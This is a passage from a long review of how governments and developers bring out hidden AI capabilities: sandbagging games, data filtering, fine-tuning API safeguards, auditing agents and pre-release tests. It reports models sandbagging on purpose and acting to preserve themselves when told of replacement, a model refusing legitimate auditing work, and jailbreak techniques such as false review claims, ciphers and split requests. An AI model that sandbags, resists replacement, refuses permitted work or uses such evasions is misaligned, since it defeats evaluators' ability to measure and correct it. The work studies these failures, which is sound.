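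The prompting results from the first phase show how hard it is to identify sandbagging from improved performance. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including jailbreaks, encouragement and a psalm, on the theory that a sudden improvement would reveal a sandbagging model. But some honest models improved with prompts unrelated to the task, and some of them improved more than Cedar did. A later analysis found that prompts had helped no more on tasks where a model was sandbagging than on other tasks.

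The prompts were informative only when the researchers compared each model with the version the red team had made it from. Sandbagging models then generally showed the larger improvement. An outside evaluator would need the company to supply an earlier version, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that a company would usually have one that was similarly capable and known to be honest.

Probes of the models' internals correctly gave strong signs of deception in Cedar, but they missed Oak and sometimes reacted to harmless quirks. The blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, since noise might disrupt whatever was holding a model back. Models that were performing further below their originals tended to improve more with noise (a correlation of 0.74), and the pattern was similar whether or not the model had its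 password. The noise test therefore showed that a model was underperforming, but not why.

For many government decisions, the reason a model got a particular score before fine-tuning is secondary. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network, it needs the score after fine-tuning and doesn't have to explain the earlier one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, in the short term, developers train models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging.

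There are still good reasons to want better ways of detecting when a model is hiding its abilities. If a developer has trained a model to fool its examiners, or the model has started concealing its abilities without anyone intending it, correcting one score is not an adequate response. Some important tasks also have no clear right answer to train on, so an evaluator has to decide whether to believe the model's ordinary performance.

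### Would a real sandbagging model be harder to train?

Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Cedar and Oak had learned to perform badly under certain conditions, and nothing suggests they had any further goal that the training threatened. A model that hid its abilities in pursuit of a goal might perform well during training, leaving nothing to correct, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues see this as a serious reason to be cautious about their own success.

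On the other hand, a real sandbagging model might be easier to catch. Today's models often write out their reasoning, so a model that had to decide when to underperform might do so in text that a tester could read. The red team avoided this by training the behaviour in directly, which better represents a developer deliberately hiding a model's abilities than sandbagging that arises by accident in training.

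Another limitation is that the two games included only ten models in total, and every sandbagging model came from the same Llama model, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the results. The tests also had clear right answers, unlike most research tasks, for which writing a perfect demonstration may be impossible. If a model reasons at length before answering, training it on another model's solutions might disrupt its reasoning and lower its scores.

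*The Elicitation Game* addresses the worry that the locks were too weak. As Taylor and colleagues summarise it, Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models that were harder to unlock. Fine-tuning still recovered the hidden abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, failed. Work on internal methods has continued with *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reports that sandbagging comes with systematic changes in how a model organises its computation, and that these changes can guide attempts to recover the hidden ability.

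Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative when nobody can write a good demonstration, because the tester only has to score the answers. But it can reinforce only what the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to underperform selectively. These models resisted attempts to bring out their abilities through reinforcement learning in simulated biosecurity and AI research tasks, while doing as well as before on related tasks. So the good results from fine-tuning on correct examples do not extend to every kind of training a fine-tuning service might offer.

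### Knowledge the model never learned

A password-locked model still has the ability. To make a model safer, developers may try to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, and a government may want to know whether they succeeded.

One approach is to train a finished model to lose the knowledge, but Che and colleagues undid the effects of leading methods of this kind in as few as 16 fine-tuning steps.

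A developer can instead filter the subject out of the data before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out knowledge relevant to biological threats. The filtering lowered performance on that subject, and the effect was much harder to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, reports that recovering the lost performance took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 305 million tokens of text. That is hundreds of times as many steps as Che and colleagues needed.

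Opinions differ on how reassuring this is. In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Casper, then at UK AISI, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at UK AISI, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing. Both can be right, because the filtering held up far better than other safeguards, but 10,000 steps on a model this small is still cheap for anyone who has suitable text and knows how to run the training.

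*Deep Ignorance* found another weakness in the filtered language models, unrelated to fine-tuning. Although they lacked dangerous information, they could still use it if a prompt or search tool supplied it.

### UK AISI's experiment with protein models

Maiwald and colleagues then ran a cleaner version of the experiment on protein language models. These models learn by filling in missing parts of proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. AISI's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that some have cited data filtering as a reason release is safe.

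The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained each size both with and without virus proteins in the data. They could therefore compare each filtered model with one that differed only in the missing data, which evaluators of commercial models can almost never do. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2, a DNA model, on the virus genomes that its developers had left out, and some of its abilities improved. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored.

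Filtering made the models worse on virus proteins, as intended, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved on virus proteins as they got larger and filtered models mostly did not. In predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models got only 36% of the benefit of the increase in size on virus proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins. In the largest model, however, most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the researchers could detect hardly any loss for some other families.

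They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered in overall performance. The table shows how much computing was needed to recover the basic skill of filling in missing amino acids. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The costs use the researchers' assumed price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

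| Model size (parameters) | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under $2 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Predicting mutations took less compute, at most about 7 exaFLOPs for the largest model. The training slightly worsened performance on non-virus proteins but improved performance on virus proteins by far more.

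Fine-tuning succeeded here in a different way than it did with Cedar and Oak, where one example uncovered an ability the models already had. The training material supplied the missing knowledge, more than a billion tokens of it for the largest model, and the models appear to have learned it from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues found that proficiency with a virus family depended on having data from that family.

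Filtering training data does not always fully remove an ability, because a filter can miss relevant material and a model can sometimes work out part of what is missing from what is left. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-virus proteins raised its average score for predicting virus mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model without any of the forbidden data, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report on related research into Evo 2, which found that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

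Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They trained each model only once, on one design, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and longer training would probably have made filtering more effective. Their costs leave out finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most sequences are public, but may be hard in other fields. They also measured skill with virus proteins, which nobody can yet convert into a probability of harm.

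### What this means for closed models

The largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards, so the costs do not carry over directly. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation in training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 3 billion parameters and the 1.3 billion tokens of the full fine-tuning run, this gives about 24 exaFLOPs, the upper figure in the table. Suppose that a closed model with a trillion parameters could relearn a filtered subject from 305 million tokens, as the model in *Deep Ignorance* did. At the same prices and efficiency, that would cost about $6,000. A larger model might need more data, as Maiwald and colleagues found with proteins, although earlier work on GPT-2 models had pointed the other way. Even at ten times the price, computing would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

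With a closed model, access is the bigger obstacle. A customer of a fine-tuning service would have to get hundreds of millions of tokens on a dangerous subject past the company's checks, which is much harder than slipping in a few disguised examples. So filtering the pretraining data probably protects a closed model better against its customers than against someone who has stolen the weights. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested the method at Anthropic, whose commercial models are closed. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to the score from guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

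To check such a filter, a government would need much more than the usual fine-tuning access. It would have to collect a large amount of specialist text and send it to the company, with the content checks turned off. If a short training run had no effect, that would show that the knowledge was not easy to bring out, but it would be little evidence of what a patient attacker could teach the model.

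The evaluator should also give the model a search tool, since filtered language models can use information they are given. In Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-120b, web browsing and removing refusals likewise improved the model's performance in biology more than extra training did. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to a test of a commercial model, since a leading company did the work with its own methods. But a company fine-tuning its own model has full access to it, so an outside evaluator who found equally little improvement from training could not be as sure that the training had been good enough.

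A fine-tuning API could in principle be enough to uncover abilities hidden by sandbagging. The most successful method in the game needed only a worked example, a training run and a way to question the trained model. An API would not allow probes, which need access to the model's internals, but the blue team had that access throughout the first phase and gained little from it. Some details of the service would matter, however, because the testers set the learning rate (how strongly each step changes the weights) by hand for each model and compared copies from several points in the run. They also trained on one example, whereas OpenAI's public service requires at least ten.

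The correct solutions used as examples may be the hardest part to reproduce. In the game, a stronger model wrote them. An evaluator testing the most capable model has no stronger model to use, so human experts would have to write them. The game allowed only 16 examples to represent this situation, and one was enough. But people already knew how to solve the game's tasks, and a government may be most concerned about an ability that few of its own experts have.

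## Tests of the fine-tuning services that companies sell

Anyone testing what a dishonest customer could do has to get past the company's protections. Companies screen the training data, test the finished model, monitor how customers use it, and limit who can fine-tune which model.

### How companies protect their services

OpenAI rejects a training file if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a harmless file for GPT-4.1 mini after accepting the same file for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very strict setting. The file may not have been as harmless as the customer thought. If the account is accurate, though, OpenAI screens more strictly for some models than for others, and its public moderation model does not reliably predict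 which files the service will accept.

When a finished model fails its safety test, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed so that the customer can improve the data, but a dishonest customer gets the same information.

The results of these tests can also change. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, settings and random seed that had earlier produced a passing model, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, found that safety scores also varied with the random seed and the randomness of a model's answers. A model close to a company's threshold could therefore pass or fail partly by luck, and a government's finding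 about a service may not hold a month later.

Monitoring continues after the customer starts using the model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful answers without changing the model's behaviour. Such filters can still work after fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, if the company applies them to fine-tuned models. Since November 2026, businesses that resell Gemini have been able to label each request with an anonymous user ID. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* explain that this lets Google trace a violation to one person without acting against the whole business.

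Amazon's cloud company, AWS, asks customers to explain their use of its Bedrock service when its automated systems detect a possible violation, and it can suspend customers who do not reply. It also tests the responses of fine-tuned models, and may charge for fine-tuning jobs that fail. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

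In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the safety measures of eight AI companies. It listed fine-tuning services for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had each released the weights of at least one model, so anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune those models without passing a company's checks.

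The companies' own documentation shows how much has changed since then:

| Company | November 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Apparently none |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite | Includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite |

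Anthropic has never offered the public much fine-tuning. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning a Claude model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Anthropic model that customers could fine-tune, and only in AWS's Oregon region. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model reached the end of its life on 10 September 2026 in most regions, including Oregon. Unless AWS has since added another Claude model, the public can no longer fine-tune any.

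OpenAI's fine-tuning service has almost closed. The company scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. The fine-tuned versions of each model will shut down with it. The last date for new fine-tuning jobs is 6 January 2027, so a customer who trains a model that day will have about a week to use it.

Some public fine-tuning of OpenAI's models remains available through Microsoft, which also sells them. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) extended training on those two models for existing customers.

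Google is still adding models to its fine-tuning services. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash for that method. A year earlier, customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship model in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. But Google Cloud's November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon list many features, and do not include tuning. None of the three companies now appears to let the public fine-tune its most capable model.

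Amazon also offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. A service's checks give little protection when the model is open-weight, since a customer whose training file fails them can download the weights and train them elsewhere.

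OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closed to new customers, so a government body without an existing account would have to ask OpenAI for access, and OpenAI would then know who the customer was.

### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI and the University of Oxford, showed that checks which judge each example separately cannot by themselves prevent misuse. A stronger check would consider the training data and the finished model together.

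Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built a check of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate how dangerous the fine-tuning job was from 0 to 10 before any customer could use the result. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with no extra training. They chose it over the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse some of the work.

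The agent could read individual training examples and get a summary of the whole file, so that it would not miss a few bad examples among many. It could ask both models the same question and compare the answers. It could also run a set of 330 harmful requests, either in their standard form or adapted to suspicious patterns in the data. The adapted requests mattered because some altered models looked fairly safe under standard questions and gave harmful answers only in particular circumstances.

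Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, based on attacks from earlier research, and five harmless ones. They had run all of them through OpenAI's public service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the harmful ones had got past its defences. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set.

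The table shows how often audits of harmful jobs raised an alarm, first with a cut-off high enough to avoid all false alarms and then with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
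| The same, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

At the 1% rate, checking only the data or only the model's answers to standard requests caught less than a quarter of the harmful jobs. Checking both, and using the data to decide what to ask the model, caught more than twice as many. At the same rate, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time and could often explain what the attacker was trying to do.

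The 56.2% detection rate, measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, is less reliable than it looks. The 1% was a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, and raising the cut-off to remove it reduced detection to 6.2%. The real false-alarm rate could easily be 5% even if the 100 audits were independent, and they may not be, because they covered only five models. Egler and colleagues also set the cut-off on the same audits that they used to measure detection.

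Combining several audits gave steadier results. In one version, ten agents audited each job and another agent read their reports, investigated further if necessary and gave the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the models, this caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The drawback is that every job needs at least ten times as much auditing.

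### False alarms and their cost

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% could be a serious problem for a company. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are malicious. At Egler and colleagues' rates, the agent would flag about six of the ten and about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. The company could have people review the flagged jobs, but rejecting them all would anger many honest customers.

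Some false alarms were also partly right. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, and the model then sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. Another used Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that weakened refusals in the experiments on open-weight models. An auditor that reports this describes the model's behavior correctly but wrongly suspects the customer of intending harm. A skilled auditor may also find a way to make an ordinary model misbehave and then blame the fine-tuning.

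Egler and colleagues do not think their agent is ready for commercial use, because attackers would still often get past it. They tried to distract it with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Limits on who can fine-tune would help, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Attackers who have to prove their identity and risk losing access get far fewer attempts than those who can open a new account after every rejection.

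### Successors in 2026

Egler and colleagues suggested that access to the model's internals would improve detection, and two later methods use it. *CANARY* (2026) runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares its internal activity. It filters out changes in style and looks for changes in activity related to safety. It needs neither generated answers nor labelled examples of harm. The reason for examining internal activity is that when only 1–5% of the training data is bad, the harm may not show up in what the model writes.

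*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the weight changes from training with reference sets of earlier fine-tuning runs. It reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Across four models, the method scored 0.995 when 5% of the training served a harmful purpose. It scored 0.998 when the comparison models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. This second result is useful because a company might have a good reason to train on harmful requests, such as teaching a model to refuse them. Egler and colleagues' agent, with all its tools, scored 0.811.

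The two scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and different harmful jobs. An AUROC near 1 also does not guarantee a false-alarm rate low enough for a service with thousands of honest customers. But an average of 0.995 is strong, and because a company has the weights of every model it fine-tunes, it could use this method alongside an auditing agent.

An outside tester usually doesn't have the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) instead queries the original and fine-tuned models and compares the probabilities they give to possible next tokens. Its first stage needs only the five most likely tokens at each position, and the auditor never sees the training data. The method looks only for a task on which someone has trained the model to give biased content, and it assumes that this task is already on the auditor's list of candidates. A government could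 use something like it to check a fine-tuned model it was buying, but it would be less useful for finding out whether customers can remove a model's refusals.

### Why these tests reveal little about a model's highest ability

A test of a public service can show that a customer with a certain budget and skill got a harmful model past the checks on a certain date. If the tester also submits harmless jobs, as Egler and colleagues did, the test can show how much the protections inconvenience honest customers. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a customer with more skill or patience might succeed.

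A test of a fine-tuning service shows little about how dangerous the company's best model could be, partly because customers usually cannot fine-tune that model. A tester who got past every check on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, would have learned something about OpenAI's checks but almost nothing about the abilities of GPT-6.

A service's training may also be a poor way to bring out a model's abilities. Google Cloud explained in its December 2025 documentation that supervised fine-tuning leaves out the model's thinking process, and advised customers to turn thinking off or minimize it when using the tuned model. That suits sorting documents or writing in a fixed format, but it might lower the model's scores on hard problems in biology or hacking. Google also limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to smaller adapters than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so customers had less room to change the more capable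 model.

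## What governments and companies have reported about their joint tests

No public report by UK AISI, CAISI, OpenAI or Anthropic describes a government fine-tuning a closed model before its release. Governments may have done so in confidential tests.

The most direct evidence is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. UK AISI warned that it may be underestimating what models can do, partly because "We often do not have access to fine-tuning APIs". Companies instead let it send prompts to saved versions of their models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. The word "often" suggests that UK AISI can sometimes fine-tune models, but it named no model or company, and it may have used only the fine-tuning services open to any customer.

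UK AISI's researchers have fine-tuned open-weight models, as in the sandbagging game, and have studied the weaknesses of commercial fine-tuning services. Neither required a company to give them access to an unreleased model. Outside researchers who fine-tuned OpenAI's closed models, such as Egler and colleagues, also used its public fine-tuning service on models already on sale.

### Helpful-only models, disabled filters and fine-tuning

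Public accounts are often vague about what a tester received. In May 2026, for example, CAISI announced that developers frequently give it models with "reduced or removed safeguards" (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The phrase could mean a helpful-only model, a model with its filters switched off, or both. It doesn't imply fine-tuning, which the announcement never mentions.

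Filters may block a helpful-only model's answer about nerve agents before the tester sees it. A model that still has its own refusals may decline to answer even with the filters off. Only fine-tuning lets the tester change the model, so Charnock and colleagues class the ability to turn filters on and off as black-box access.

Google DeepMind once gave outside testing groups "the ability to turn down or turn off safety filters", according to a passage quoted in the June 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Changing the filters would not have removed any refusals that came from the model's training.

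The table shows the access and time that the published accounts describe for six government tests. None of these accounts lists fine-tuning.

| Model | Tester | Access | Time | Changes the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | US and UK | Pre-release version | "Limited period" | None in the joint report |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK | Early version without all its safeguards | "Limited period" | None in the joint report |
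| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US | Early access, then the released product | Not stated | Fixed an attack within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK | Helpful-only versions, prototype safeguards, some protections off | From May to August | Retrained filters, changed product settings and enforcement |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | US and UK | Helpful-only versions, versions with none to all of the safeguards, filter scores | Not stated | Patched flaws and restructured the safeguards |
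| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK | Late pre-release version | A week or less | None attributed to the test |

### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. The piece *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that UK AISI had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would otherwise have said so. Anthropic had also described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it.

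When Anthropic upgraded the model that October, the two governments tested it together. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and gives far more detail than most later accounts. US AISI has since been renamed CAISI.

For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software described a task and the available tools, ran each command the model proposed, and returned the result until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried this on practice tasks and corrected faults in the prompts and tools. All of this work was meant to get the best performance from the model without changing the model itself.

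UK AISI counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The upgraded model solved 90% of the 29 tasks suited to a technically minded beginner, compared with 82% for the June version. It solved 36% of the 14 harder tasks, compared with 29% for the June version, a difference of one task.

The testers also used a partial substitute for fine-tuning: when the model failed a task, they gave it hints or corrected its steps to see how much help it needed. In one task with three security flaws, it consistently found two, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic flaw at the centre of the task. A failure with hints is better evidence of a real limit than a failure without them, although training on similar problems might still have changed the result.

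The testers easily bypassed the safeguards. UK AISI reused an attack prompt it had written for the June version, and the model complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. The attack barely affected the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, which fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. So in 2024, a tester trying to get past refusals could do almost as well with a good jailbreak as with a helpful-only model.

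Jailbreaking has become much harder for some models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests took an expert ten minutes on the first system, but more than seven hours and a new kind of attack on the second. UK AISI has found such a "universal" jailbreak for every system it has tested. However, a tester who spends a day finding one has less time to measure what the model can do, so helpful-only versions have become more valuable to governments.

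The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 shows how prompting alone can leave a result in doubt. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted the prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On UK AISI's own set of 47 challenges, it solved only 79% of the beginner tasks, compared with 90% for the best earlier model, and the two tied at 46% on the next difficulty level. These mixed results may mean that o1 had trouble using its tools. Fixed formats, such as those for tool calls, are among the easiest things to teach by fine-tuning, so even a small training run could have helped the testers determine whether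 o1 failed tasks because of its tool use or because it lacked hacking skill.

In both reports, the institutes wrote that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. They shared their first findings with the companies before release, but neither report mentions any change a company made in response.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two governments. Most of that work tested whether an attacker could get past the models' safeguards, rather than what the models could do without them.

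OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) covers two projects. In the first, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, the attacker could control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

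In the second project, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided helpful-only versions of its models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. It switched off some protections so that UK AISI could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built test configurations in response to what UK AISI found.

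UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI used some of the institute's jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitoring system. It also fixed faults in the product's configuration that had let harmful material in or out unchecked. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards much stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

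Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks. Both governments received several versions of the filters, before and after release. They could start with an unprotected model, develop an attack, and refine it against increasingly protected versions. Anthropic also showed them the scores the filters gave each exchange, so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding.

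The testers got past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, or split them into pieces that looked harmless separately. Anthropic patched the false-review flaw and improved its detection of disguised text. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch for that jailbreak alone would have left similar attacks possible. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account, this system had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which the company was still using to improve its defences.

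Neither company lists fine-tuning here, which is unsurprising because filters of this kind are separate from the model. A tester can attack them without retraining the model, and filter scores or a monitor's reasoning are more useful for that purpose. Anthropic's testers also used the helpful-only versions to measure capabilities. Fine-tuning could have helped with that, since a helpful-only model can still underperform.

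Both companies gave the testers advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI pointed out that this could let UK AISI find some failures that a malicious user would struggle to reach. The tests were useful for finding and fixing faults, but they were a poor measure of how often customers would manage to exploit them.

### The week before Claude Sonnet 4.5

UK AISI received a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, shortly before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes how the company tested the model, includes UK AISI's findings. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test the model, and in another that outside evaluators had one week. Either period is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues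 report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had only one week.

UK AISI tested how the model behaved when it learned it would be replaced. In 16.6% of scenarios, the model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. It acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. This lower rate of self-preservation is hard to interpret because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual. UK AISI described its work as preliminary and warned that the percentages do not indicate how the model would behave in ordinary use.

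Apollo Research found that the model sometimes sandbagged, or strategically underperformed, when the context suggested that a high score would lead to it losing knowledge. The testers had supplied the motive, but this was still a leading closed model sandbagging shortly before release. The natural next step would have been to fine-tune the model on correct answers and see how far its scores rose, but the card does not describe either outside group doing this. Anthropic's own staff examined the model's internal activity before release, so the company had much deeper access than its outside testers.

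A week is long enough to run many fine-tuning jobs, but not much time to write expert examples, choose settings, repeat the training and investigate odd results. Lack of time also kept the blue team in the sandbagging game from training on the hacking challenges. If governments had fine-tuning access but no more time, they could probably use it on only a few of the most important tasks.

Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests also have a drawback, because a model can change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is no longer close to the released one. Anthropic found no significant differences between the tested and released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the behaviour that it and the outside testers had studied.

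### How much of the testing is public

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before and after release by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI did not list the models or say how long each test took. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and it says in its review of that year that it tested more systems than ever before. The two totals are not comparable, because CAISI counts evaluations and UK AISI counts systems. Neither shows how many tests went beyond prompting.

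Public accounts of testing in 2026 have mostly reported scores. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that UK AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

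Nobody needs fine-tuning to interpret a success like that. Fine-tuning matters more when a model fails and the government has to decide whether the failure is reassuring. Prompted models are succeeding more often at hacking tasks, so the strongest case for fine-tuning access may now lie in fields where models still do badly, or seem to.

Governments are not guaranteed even the chance to prompt a model before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

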